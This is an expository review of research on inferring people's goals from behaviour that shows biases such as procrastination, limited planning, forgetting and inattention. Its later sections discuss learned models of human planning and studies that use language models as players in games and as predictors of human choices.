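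Economists usually assume exponential discounting instead, in which each extra day of delay divides the value by the same factor. Someone who discounts this way and thinks the report is worth writing will start at once, because waiting only shrinks the net benefit.

The observer can reverse the calculation to infer the reward, $R$, from her behaviour. She works on the last day only if $-1 + R/3$ is positive, so $R$ is more than 3. She waits on the earlier days only if $-\tfrac12 + R/4$ is greater than $-1 + R/3$, so $R$ is less than 6. Her delay and her last-minute effort together show that the reward is worth between three and six times the cost of the work. An observer who assumes that she never discounts would conclude from the first day's delay that $R$ is below 1, and could not then explain why she works on the last day.

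The observer in Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, who allowed only for random noise, misjudged how much Alice cared about her task in roughly this way. They also simulated an observer who thought Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter and estimated her reward, her noise and the strength of her discounting together. The second observer never became confident that she didn't care. The two observers would have disagreed even more if the deadline had been longer than nine days.

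The woman with the report does not foresee that she will feel the same way tomorrow. Economists call such a person naive, and call someone who correctly predicts her own later choices sophisticated. A sophisticated person may still procrastinate. On the day before the deadline, she knows that she will work tomorrow if she waits, and waiting is still worth more to her (0.325) than working now (0.10). But a delay of twenty days is worth only 0.096 to her, so she will not wait if she expects to delay that long. The naive person never expects such a long delay, so she keeps waiting until the deadline, however far away it is.

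### Two ways to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied this method to imaginary people looking for lunch in a small grid of streets. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in there instead. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. Alice's walk makes little sense whichever place she prefers, because another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to where she started. But it makes sense if she prefers the café from a distance and naively doesn't foresee that the doughnuts will tempt her up close. Her preference changes because each restaurant gives some of its value on arrival and the rest a step later. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation.

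Evans and colleagues wrote a program that compares many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which restaurants are open, discount rates and amounts of noise, for people who are naive, sophisticated or don't discount at all. From Alice's walk, the program infers that either she is naive or her choices are very noisy. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

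The calculation can account for false beliefs in the same way. Suppose a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed. If she thought it was open, she may have been heading for noodles and settled for the café, so her walk suggests she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her walk doesn't indicate whether she likes noodles, and avoiding temptation becomes a better explanation.

In another test, the program's input was three trips by one person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café after a detour like Beth's. It gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

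Evans and colleagues compared the program's answers with human judgements because the imaginary walkers had no real preferences to check against. They told 120 people that the walkers knew which restaurants were open, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. These participants gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. Other participants, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth, wrote their own explanations without this information. Their three leading explanations for each walk were the same as the program's, and both ranked temptation below false beliefs and simple preferences. Temptation ranked lower because it explains the walks only if the two restaurants' values fall within a narrow range.

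Finally, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 per cent concluded that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues treat this as a match for the program's 0.59, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The walker chose doughnuts twice as often as the café, so the result shows that many people don't simply count visits.

Agreement with human judges is also weaker evidence than agreement with the truth, and Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, found a case in which people's shared expectations were wrong. Their participants chose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and a stranger, and also predicted one another's choices. They expected others to be bothered more by getting less than the stranger than by getting more, but their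 actual choices showed the opposite. A program that imitated their predictions would have made the same error.

### The same delays can fit any discount rate

The calculation about the report assumed that the observer knew how steeply the woman discounts. Suppose instead that she divides values by $1 + kd$ and he does not know $k$. She will still wait until the last day and then work if $k$ is 0.1 and the reward is 1.3, if $k$ is 1 and the reward is 4, or if $k$ is 3 and the reward is 10. He cannot tell from one such episode whether she is a little impatient about something minor or very impatient about something important.

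Watching many people do many tasks does not remove the difficulty. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study people for whom the net benefit of doing a task varies randomly from day to day. These people discount quasi-hyperbolically, meaning they take an extra fixed fraction off the value of everything that is not immediate. Heidhues and Strack prove that those who have not yet done the task become more likely to do it as the deadline approaches. Conversely, they prove that any record in which this likelihood never falls is compatible with any discounting, given a suitable distribution of benefits, whether the people are sophisticated or fully naive.

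A perfectly patient person can therefore look like a procrastinator. She may be waiting for a day when the work is easy, and become less choosy as the days run out. Steinhardt and Evans's observer avoided this problem because he knew the work was equally hard every day. *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting* examines tasks with a series of deadlines and a further penalty for missing each one, and finds in numerical examples that the problem remains. Forgetting may be easier to detect in theory, but the note suggests that it is probably hard to detect in practice too.

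An observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future may still be unable to help her, because reward functions that fit her behaviour equally well can lead to different advice. For example, a person might halve the value of anything that happens tomorrow, and be able to go to the seaside today or stay at home. Any reward function that fits her behaviour can be changed by adding 1 for going to the seaside today and subtracting 2 from everything she could do there tomorrow. She halves the loss, so the two changes cancel out when she chooses today. Tomorrow, every option at the seaside is worse by the same amount, so she chooses among them as before. The new rewards therefore fit her behaviour as well as the old ones. But a helper who wants to correct her impatience and counts both days equally will find the seaside worth 1 less under the new rewards. If it was better than home by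 0.5 under the old rewards, he will now tell her to stay at home.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a general result of this kind for noisy versions of naive and sophisticated planning. Even unlimited data about someone's behaviour under one form of discounting generally leaves her rewards too uncertain to work out what she should do under another. This seriously limits a helper trying to correct her discounting, because the helper has to find the best policy under a different form. To do that, the helper needs an assumption about the rewards themselves, for example that an hour on the beach is worth the same on either day.

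### Short plans and slips

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) builds three kinds of human mistake into one planner. The planner looks a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that part of the plan and then plans again, so it can make mistakes like leaving the house without the keys. With a small probability, it takes an action it did not plan, such as dropping something. It can also temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as people do when they misspell a word.

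They tested this planner on a puzzle in which a character wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. Eighteen people watched 16 animations and said, at several points, which gem the character was after. In one animation, the character uses a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. The participants recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, and inference with the new planner gave the same result. Inference with the Boltzmann model shifted towards the yellow gem, which the character could still reach without a key. The Boltzmann model assumes that everyone plans to the end, so it makes wasting a key on the way to the red gem very unlikely.

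In a second experiment, the character stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", the 27 participants took the goal to be "pear", but the Boltzmann observer favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there. Across all the animations, the new planner's answers correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.87 in the puzzle and 0.86 with the blocks.

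Simpler models matched people slightly better than the fuller planner on puzzle animations that contained only slips. The Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes with the blocks, probably because the character could undo them in one or two moves, so they looked like slips. Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to match the participants' answers, which could have favoured the model with more settings. However, the fuller planner still did better under most of the settings they tried.

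The participants often inferred the goal without being able to say what had gone wrong. When asked about the last animations they had seen, 70 per cent noticed that the character with the blocks had made a mistake, but they correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. Asking observers to point out mistakes may therefore underestimate how well they allow for them.

How far ahead a person plans can vary with the person and the problem. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate a person's planning budget along with their goal. They describe someone in a maze who goes to an orange star when it is easy to find, but goes to a blue star when finding the way to the orange one takes more searching, even though the orange star is no further away. The Boltzmann model can't explain the change, because its probabilities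 depend only on what the options are worth and not on how hard it is to work that out. A model of a planner with a small budget can explain it, and also suggests that telling the person which way to turn at the start would help.

Trying every possible budget would be slow if each needed its own calculation. Jacob and colleagues use search methods that improve an answer step by step, so one search to a depth of 20 also yields the answers at depths 1 to 19.

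Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated people who planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. It predicted 44 per cent of their next moves, against 20 per cent for the Boltzmann model. It also recovered the planning depths almost perfectly, so they attribute the remaining errors to its estimates of what the exits were worth. The simulated people's goals were harder to recover than their limits, even though they planned exactly as the method assumes.

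With real people the gains in accuracy were tiny. In nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener, the method identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time when it estimated a budget for each level of skill, compared with 83.9 per cent for a Boltzmann model fitted in the same way. When the researchers grouped the rounds by difficulty instead, the Boltzmann model did better, with 83.5 per cent against 82.7. In chess, a model that estimated how long players searched predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for one that varied a different feature of the search. The estimated budgets were plausible, since they rose with players' ratings and with the time available. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that the chess players wanted to win, so the chess results don't show that the method can infer a player's goal and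 budget together.

### Biases that reveal goals

It seems natural that a perfectly rational person would be the easiest to understand. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often false. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value $V(s)$ of being in a state for someone who always acts in the best way:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

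Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. *What are biases, anyway?* points out that theories of preference mostly use only two mathematical forms, rankings and numerical values. Biases are more varied, but Chan and colleagues can represent many of them by changing one part of this equation.

| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
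|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action, $\max$ | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities, $P$ | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are | Optimism |
| Probabilities, $P$ | Likely outcomes seem nearly certain | Illusion of control |
| Reward, $r$ | Losses count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future | The most intense moment dominates | Neglect of duration |
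| Discounting, $\gamma$ | Later rewards count for less, or for nothing after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

In one example, a car has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two other cars whether or not she likes speed, so an observer can't tell whether she does. A driver who plans only a short way ahead will leave the road to overtake if she likes speed enough, and otherwise merges normally.

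Chan and colleagues simulated this with four possible reward functions and measured the observer's log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability he gives to the true one. Giving all four equal probability results in a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The observer's loss was 1.38 when drivers planned seven steps ahead, so he had learned almost nothing. It fell to 0.69 when they planned three steps ahead, about what he would get by giving the true reward function a probability of one half.

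Random mistakes can be informative too. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two options, however little the difference matters to her. But someone who follows the Boltzmann model makes fewer mistakes when the difference matters more, so how often she makes them shows how much she cares about it.

In 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which 30 observed steps revealed more about the reward function than rational behaviour did. Other strengths, particularly extreme ones, revealed less, so the result shows that biases can help, but not that they usually do. The observer also knew which bias the person had and how strong it was. An observer who used the Boltzmann model for people with other biases sometimes did worse than one who ignored their behaviour and kept his initial beliefs.

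Knowing the right kind of bias, even without its exact strength, was often enough to do much better than with the Boltzmann model. Even assuming the wrong one of two kinds of short-sightedness, one that discounts later rewards heavily and one that ignores them after a fixed number of steps, was better than treating the person as merely noisy.

All of these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues explain why an experiment with real people would be hard to interpret. To score the observer, the researchers would need to know what the participants really wanted. If they worked that out with a mistaken theory of human bias, they would score the observer against the wrong answers.

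### When the bias could be a preference

Loss aversion shows what the observer assumes when he writes a bias into the planner. Chan and colleagues replace a gain of $r$ by $\ln(1 + r)$ and a loss of $r$ by $-c\ln(1 + r)$, where $c$ sets the strength of the aversion. Suppose $c = 2$ and a person can bet on a fair coin to win £15 or lose £10. The bet is worth £2.50 on average, but to her it is worth

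$$\tfrac12 \ln 16 - \tfrac12 \cdot 2\ln 11 \approx -1.0,$$

so she refuses it. Chan and colleagues note that this planner is equivalent to a rational planner with the transformed rewards. Her choices therefore cannot show whether she exaggerates losses when deciding or whether they really do hurt her that much. A helper who believes she exaggerates would accept the bet for her, and one who believes that losses hurt would refuse it.

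Discounting has the same ambiguity. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a set of slides on behavioural economics, describes procrastination as a bias only relative to the standard model with exponential discounting. *Model of human (ir)rationality*, a forum post on teaching human values to AI, likewise says that our own definition determines what is a bias and what is a preference. That is right about how much weight a person should give to losses or to next year, because no fact about the world makes one weight correct, but it goes too far for false beliefs, which can be checked against the facts.

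### Biases as savings on thought

Resource rationality tries to derive biases instead of listing them. The idea is that people decide in the best way available to them, once the cost of thinking is taken into account. If $m$ is a method of deciding, they use the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the choice that } m \text{ leads to}] - \text{cost}(m).$$

If comparing phone contracts takes an evening and would save £5 on average, taking the first acceptable one may be the best method, even though it often leads to a worse contract.

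Hyperbolic discounting can arise in this way as well. Imagine someone who cares equally about every day but has only a vague idea of how good future events will be. Before thinking about an event, she expects its value to be zero on average, with variance $\sigma^2$. When she imagines it, she gets the true value plus an error, and the variance of the error grows with the delay, as $s^2 t$ for an event $t$ days away. If both are normally distributed, her best estimate is what she imagined multiplied by

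$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2 t} = \frac{1}{1 + kt}, \qquad k = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is the hyperbolic formula, but she isn't impatient at all. A helper who can predict the future more accurately should tell her what the later event will be worth and expect her to give it full weight. If she instead discounts because she cares less about later days, better information won't change her choice.

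Zhu, Katt and Kaski model false beliefs as a result of forgetting in *More Than Irrational*. Someone who has lost her phone may search in unlikely places because her memory of where she put it has faded, and each search is sensible given what she remembers. They simulate a person in a T-shaped maze who must look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching exit. At every step, she forgets each sighting of the object with probability $\theta$, and she acts as well as she can given that she forgets. With perfect memory, she looks once and walks to the correct exit. At $\theta = 0.4$, she learns to look several times before leaving. At $\theta = 0.7$, she goes back to check, and at $\theta = 1$, she guesses without looking.

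An observer who knows the maze and the form of the memory model can estimate $\theta$ from her movements. In the simulations, the average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. Some values were hard to tell apart at first, because a person with $\theta = 0.4$ and one with $\theta = 0.6$ often move the same way. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could remind her of what she had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell her where to go. It mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded the moderately forgetful, and gave directions to those who would have forgotten a reminder immediately. The experiment shows how to adapt help to a memory limit, but it doesn't show how to infer a goal, because the assistant already knew what these simulated people wanted.

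A defender of this approach can argue that it does away with normative assumptions, because thinking takes time and memory fades regardless of what anyone values, and the biases follow from these limits once psychologists have measured them. This would leave the observer less discretion than choosing freely among named biases.

A modeller can choose how much mental effort he assumes each way of deciding takes so that the model fits a person's behaviour. If he assumes that every way of deciding takes prohibitive effort except the one that leads to what she did, then whatever she does is optimal. This is the same decomposition as the one in which a person wants exactly what she does, with effort in place of rewards. He can avoid it by requiring the same effort estimates to explain her behaviour in many tasks, or by measuring the effort separately, for instance with a memory test.

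The observer must also choose which environments to consider. A customer might always take whatever is at the front of a canteen counter. If most canteens put their best food there, this habit saves her time and is the best method on average. In a canteen that puts stale cake at the front, she gets stale cake. Her choice of the cake counts as optimal if the observer averages over all canteens, but not if he considers only this one. Resource rationality does not determine which he should do.

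A helper also can't learn which costs of thinking to remove just by measuring them. A person who finds it tedious to compare pension plans would probably be glad if someone did it for her. Another person puts off making a will because thinking about death distresses her. Her distress is a cost of thinking, but it is also something she wants to avoid, and a helper who makes her face the subject would cause it. So resource rationality still requires a normative choice, but the choice is now about the costs and the environment, where at least some of the disagreement is about measurable things.

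### Limited attention and two systems

Rational inattention applies the same idea to information, by putting a price on each unit that a person gathers about her options before choosing. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, build on a model by Matějka and McKay in which the chance that she chooses option $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{w_j\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}{\sum_\ell w_\ell\,e^{v_\ell/\lambda}}.$$

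Here $v_j$ is what option $j$ is really worth on this occasion, $\lambda$ is the cost of a unit of information, and $w_j$ is her average probability of choosing $j$ over all the occasions she thinks possible. Without the weights $w_j$, this is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to $1/\lambda$.

The weights can reverse an inference. Suppose a woman expects coffee to be better than tea on most days, so she gives coffee a weight of 0.9 and tea 0.1. Today the tea is better by one unit, and $\lambda$ is 1. She still chooses coffee 77 per cent of the time, because checking which is better today is not worth the effort. An observer who leaves out the weights would conclude that today's coffee is better by 1.2 units. If an option's weight is zero, she never chooses it, and an observer can then learn very little about its value from her choices.

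Kristensen and Zhu show that what an economist can recover from a person's choices depends on what he knows about her expectations. He can recover most if he knows that they are correct. If he doesn't know them, and they may be wrong, he can still recover how the options' values depend on the things he observes, provided that those things vary enough. He can also recover her expectations if no unobserved differences between people affect the choices. Otherwise, he has to assume that her expectations are not too far from the truth. These results require that people divide their attention in the best possible way, so they don't cover someone who is distracted by a bright label.

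*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) allows for such distractions. In its model, a person deliberates with probability α and takes the option she ranks highest. Otherwise she acts on impulse and chooses each option with probability proportional to its attractiveness, which may depend on how familiar or eye-catching it is.

They prove that choices from pairs and triples of options are enough to recover α, the ranking and the attractiveness of every option. In an invented example, a woman offered fruit, cake and jelly takes fruit 60 per cent of the time, cake 30 per cent and jelly 10 per cent. When she is offered only cake and jelly, she takes cake 87.5 per cent of the time and jelly 12.5 per cent.

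Suppose that on reflection she ranks fruit above cake and cake above jelly. When fruit is available, she takes cake or jelly only on impulse. She takes cake three times as often as jelly, so on impulse cake must be three times as attractive. When there is no fruit, she takes jelly only on impulse. If she always acted on impulse, she would take it a quarter of the time, but she takes it an eighth of the time, so she must act on impulse half the time. When fruit is available, she chooses it 60 per cent of the time. Deliberation accounts for 50 of those percentage points and impulse for the other 10. Impulse leads her to cake 30 per cent of the time, so on impulse cake attracts her three times as strongly as fruit.

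The data determine every number in the model, but not which of them represents what she wants. She may really want fruit, with cake as a lapse. But Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula describes other people, including someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability α. In that case "fruit first" may be her doctor's opinion, and her own tastes may show only when she ignores it.

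### Language models as subjects

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI systems. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play three games that set self-interest against the common good, such as deciding how much to contribute to a shared fund. They gave the models 24 personas that gave different weights to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. They then used the moves to estimate these four weights for each persona and five features of its decision-making: how much it discounted later rounds, how often it looked only one step ahead, how precisely it chose, how much it tended to repeat its last move, and how often it acted without regard to the consequences.

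Abels and colleagues predicted new moves better when they estimated preferences and decision errors together than when they assumed optimal planning. Their estimates from one game also helped predict moves in the others, which is some evidence that the estimates captured something more general than habits of play. By contrast, preferences measured with 15 standard tests from economics and psychology did not consistently predict what the models did in the games.

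Some of the five features are hard to separate. A player who gives no weight to later rounds makes the same choices as one who never looks beyond the next step. Leaving a motive out of the model can also distort the estimates of the motives it includes. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a model with no term for altruism, in which concern for others shows up as a dislike of inequality. A missing bias could distort the estimated goals in the same way, which is one reason other researchers try to learn the whole planner from data.

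The inferred priorities broadly matched the personas, though they sometimes differed between language models and between games. Because Abels and colleagues wrote the personas, they had an independent idea of what each player was supposed to want, which nobody has for real people. But when a player told to protect the environment appears to care mostly about its own payoff, the inference could be wrong, or the language model may not have followed its instructions.

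## Learning how people decide from data

A student starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but an observer whose list of biases contains only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They think it is hopeless to identify exactly which bias a person is showing, so they tried to learn the planner from data.

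Their planner is a neural network, $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. It takes a description of the surroundings, $w$, and a reward function, $R$, and returns a policy. Training reduces the mismatch between the network's policies and the person's, added up over many tasks:

$$\sum_i \text{mismatch}\bigl(f_\theta(w_i, R_i),\ \pi_i\bigr).$$

The program learns a planner by adjusting $\theta$ with the rewards held fixed, and infers goals by adjusting the rewards with $\theta$ held fixed. It can also adjust both at once, but then it may settle on a degenerate decomposition.

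### What each method assumes

Shah and colleagues propose two methods, both of which assume that a person plans the same way in similar surroundings. In practice, they use a single network for every task. This makes it harder to explain her behavior as following a script, because the network would have to store a separate script for each of thousands of layouts. They also let rewards depend only on where she is, not on what she does there, which leaves no direct way to represent a reward for doing whatever she does.

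In a later podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he could not state the shared-planner assumption formally, because one planner can always contain a different rule for each environment. He thinks the assumption amounts to favouring simple planners, which neural networks tend to do anyway. Like other appeals to simplicity, it does not help rule out the perverse reading.

The first method assumes that the observer knows the rewards for some tasks. The program learns the planner from those tasks, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards for the others. The known rewards rule out the perverse reading. If the observer knows that a person wants to reach a certain square and sees her walk towards it, a planner that always does its worst makes the wrong prediction.

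The second method needs no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. The program first generates thousands of tasks, computes the best policy for each and trains the network to imitate those policies. It uses this rational planner to make a first estimate of the person's rewards, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit her behaviour better. Training moves in small steps, so it is unlikely to turn a planner that seeks rewards into one that avoids them, but this could still happen. Filan pointed out that the strength of the rationality assumption depends on how long training lasts and how large the steps are. Shah agreed that penalising departures from the rational planner would be easier to control.

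### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on twelve simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The first six were a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two who over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. The other six planned in the same ways but with Boltzmann noise added. Both methods used 8,000 examples of each person's behaviour, and the first also used the known rewards in 7,000 of them.

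To score an inferred reward function, the researchers computed the best policy for it and measured how much true reward that policy earned, as a share of the most anyone could earn. They also checked how often each planner and its inferred rewards predicted the person's moves after the walls had changed. These are the averages over all twelve people:

| How the observer gets the planner | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
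|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67% | 59% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 59% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Starts near rational, then adjusts both | 86% | 61% |
| Adjusts both from a random start | 3% | 69% |

The last row shows the results without either extra assumption. That version predicted each of the twelve people best, but the goals it inferred were about as useful as random ones.

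On average, both methods did better than either fixed assumption, though much of the gain came from adapting to how noisy people were. An observer who knew which of the two fixed assumptions suited each person would also have averaged about 86 per cent. Learning the bias itself helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. For them, the first method earned about 99 per cent, while the second method and the Boltzmann assumption each earned about 76 per cent.

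Learning the planner also has a drawback, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact rational planner, the observer earned 98 per cent for the perfectly rational person, about ten points more than with either learned planner. The exact planner also did better for all five people who had a bias but no noise, even though it wrongly assumed that they planned rationally. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximating planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. This conclusion fits the people without noise better than the noisy ones, for some of whom the exact planner earned only 9 per cent.

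They expected better networks to reduce the loss, but their other reservations would remain. All the people were simulated, and real people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks, so a planner learned on one kind of task may be wrong for another.

### When does an observer know the rewards?

Shah told Filan that the version with known rewards is unrealistic. The nearest real cases are paid experiments and games with a score. In a paid experiment, the observer knows how much money is at stake but not how much it matters to the participant, since a second £1,000 may be worth less to her than the first.

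Filan described how some economists get round this by paying people in lottery tickets. If each ticket adds a chance $q$ of winning a prize that a person values at $u$, then $n$ tickets are worth $nqu$ to her, so two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one. But this holds only if she values chances in proportion to their size, and people who make the usual Allais choices do not. The observer therefore has to assume how she weighs chances, which is part of the planner, in order to learn the rest of it.

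Data from games has a similar weakness. A chess player usually wants to win, but she may also want to try a new opening or let her daughter beat her. If the observer assumes she only wants to win, he will record these moves as mistakes, and the planner he learns from them will lead him to mistake similar preferences for errors elsewhere.

### People who keep making the same error

The Boltzmann model treats every choice as a fresh draw. Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the observer knows that she just wants to get there quickly, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices or journeys:

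$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the total reward a person can expect from following policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted. Better policies are more likely, but each person keeps to one policy. After a person takes route A on four mornings, the policies that take route A are more probable, so the observer predicts route A.

There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a situation and a string of random numbers and returns a choice. Each string produces a different policy. Training favours policies that earn a high reward, keeps them varied, and uses no human data. When the program interacts with a real person, it infers from her first few moves which policies she might be following.

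They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted players' moves no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate other human players, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person. It also produced better partners for a simulated human player than the Boltzmann model did. Giving those partners a memory of the player's earlier moves made little difference.

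In these tests the program knew the players' goal, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work. The Boltzmann model can identify which of two options a person prefers if she chooses it more than half the time, even when it explains her behaviour poorly. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore go too far in arguing that a model which cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the reward when it is unknown. But their own model should help with repeated mistakes. Suppose everyone either always takes $a$ or always takes $b$. Once the observer has seen a person take $b$, he expects her to keep taking it whatever she wants, so nine more repetitions add no evidence about her goal. Under the ordinary model, ten repetitions moved the odds by 22,000 to 1. The first $b$ still counts towards the wrong goal, and counts heavily if β is high or the choice affects many later rewards.

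A smaller change to the ordinary model is to let β vary with the situation, as Lerner (2024) proposes in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*. The model can then represent someone who chooses carefully at noon and carelessly at night, but as long as β stays positive, it cannot represent someone who reliably chooses the worse option at night.

### Predicting choices on a large scale

Psychologists have meanwhile trained networks on very large datasets of real choices. In 2021, Peterson and colleagues published choices13k, a dataset of online workers' decisions on more than 13,000 pairs of gambles, and trained a series of neural networks on it. The first networks could only learn versions of existing theories, such as prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. Later networks were less restricted. According to *Computational Scientific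 Discovery in Psychology*, the existing theories left much of the variation unexplained even after the networks had tuned them. The resulting account was a mixture of those theories that varied with the details of each gamble.

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) asked whether such networks had learned how people choose in general. Networks trained on the online choices predicted laboratory choices poorly, and vice versa. A network trained on laboratory data had an average squared error of 0.0277 on the online test problems, compared with 0.0130 for one trained on online data.

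Thomas and colleagues suspected that online workers guessed more. Their evidence was that when one gamble was better at every level of payoff, the online workers' choices were closer to an even split. Adding guessing and random noise to the laboratory network reduced its error to 0.0153. So even for simple gambles, the same planner did not fit both groups. The guessing explanation is convincing because hardly anyone prefers less money, but that is an assumption about what people want, and it did not come from the networks.

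The broadest model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into plain language, with over ten million choices by 60,000 participants, and used the data from nine tenths of the participants to further train the language model Llama. For the remaining participants, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with about 57 per cent for specialised psychological models, which it outperformed in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data, including one with three slot machines instead of two and one on logical reasoning.

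Critics doubt that Centaur achieves this in the way people do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted participants' answers better than the specialised models did on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even when given only the sequence of earlier answers. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat her last answer. It did predict better with the original instructions, so they had some effect. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reported that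 it could recall far more digits than people can.

A person's habit of repeating answers helps predict their choices, but it doesn't reveal their goals. They may like the option, be saving effort, or have stopped paying attention, and Centaur would make the same prediction in each case.

When a transcript states the points on offer, an observer could use Centaur as a planner, varying those points until its predictions match what a person does. This would be the first method of Shah and colleagues on a much larger scale. It would rely on the same assumptions that the participants wanted the points and that people plan the same way outside the laboratory as inside it.

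### Language models as predictors of people

A base language model has only learned to continue text. Developers usually train it further, largely on people's ratings of its answers, and call the result an aligned model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their aligned versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in games. The players bargained over money, bought goods from a seller who might be lying, negotiated prices, or repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. For each decision, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each possible answer, and counted which version's probabilities correlated better with what people did.

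The base models did better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. They also did better when both versions received identical prompts, and when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do. The typical gap in correlation was larger in bargaining (0.22 to 0.36, depending on the models' size) than in the repeated cooperation games (0.04 to 0.11).

The result reversed for games that people played only once. The aligned models won 57 comparisons to 14 on these games and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Even in bargaining, they predicted the first round better, by 61 to 32, but lost from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that training on ratings shifts a model towards behaviour that people approve of. Once players have a history together, they bluff and retaliate, which raters would be less likely to endorse.

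This explanation conflates two standards. One is behaviour that raters approve of, which Shapira and colleagues describe as cooperative and fair. The other, which they measure in the one-shot games, is Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only her own choice. In those games, the aligned models' predictions correlated with equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models. The two standards conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. The reversal shows that further training didn't simply make the models worse at everything, but it doesn't show which standard they moved towards. The study covers only models with public weights, and the opponents in the repeated games were language models, though the players did not know this for certain.

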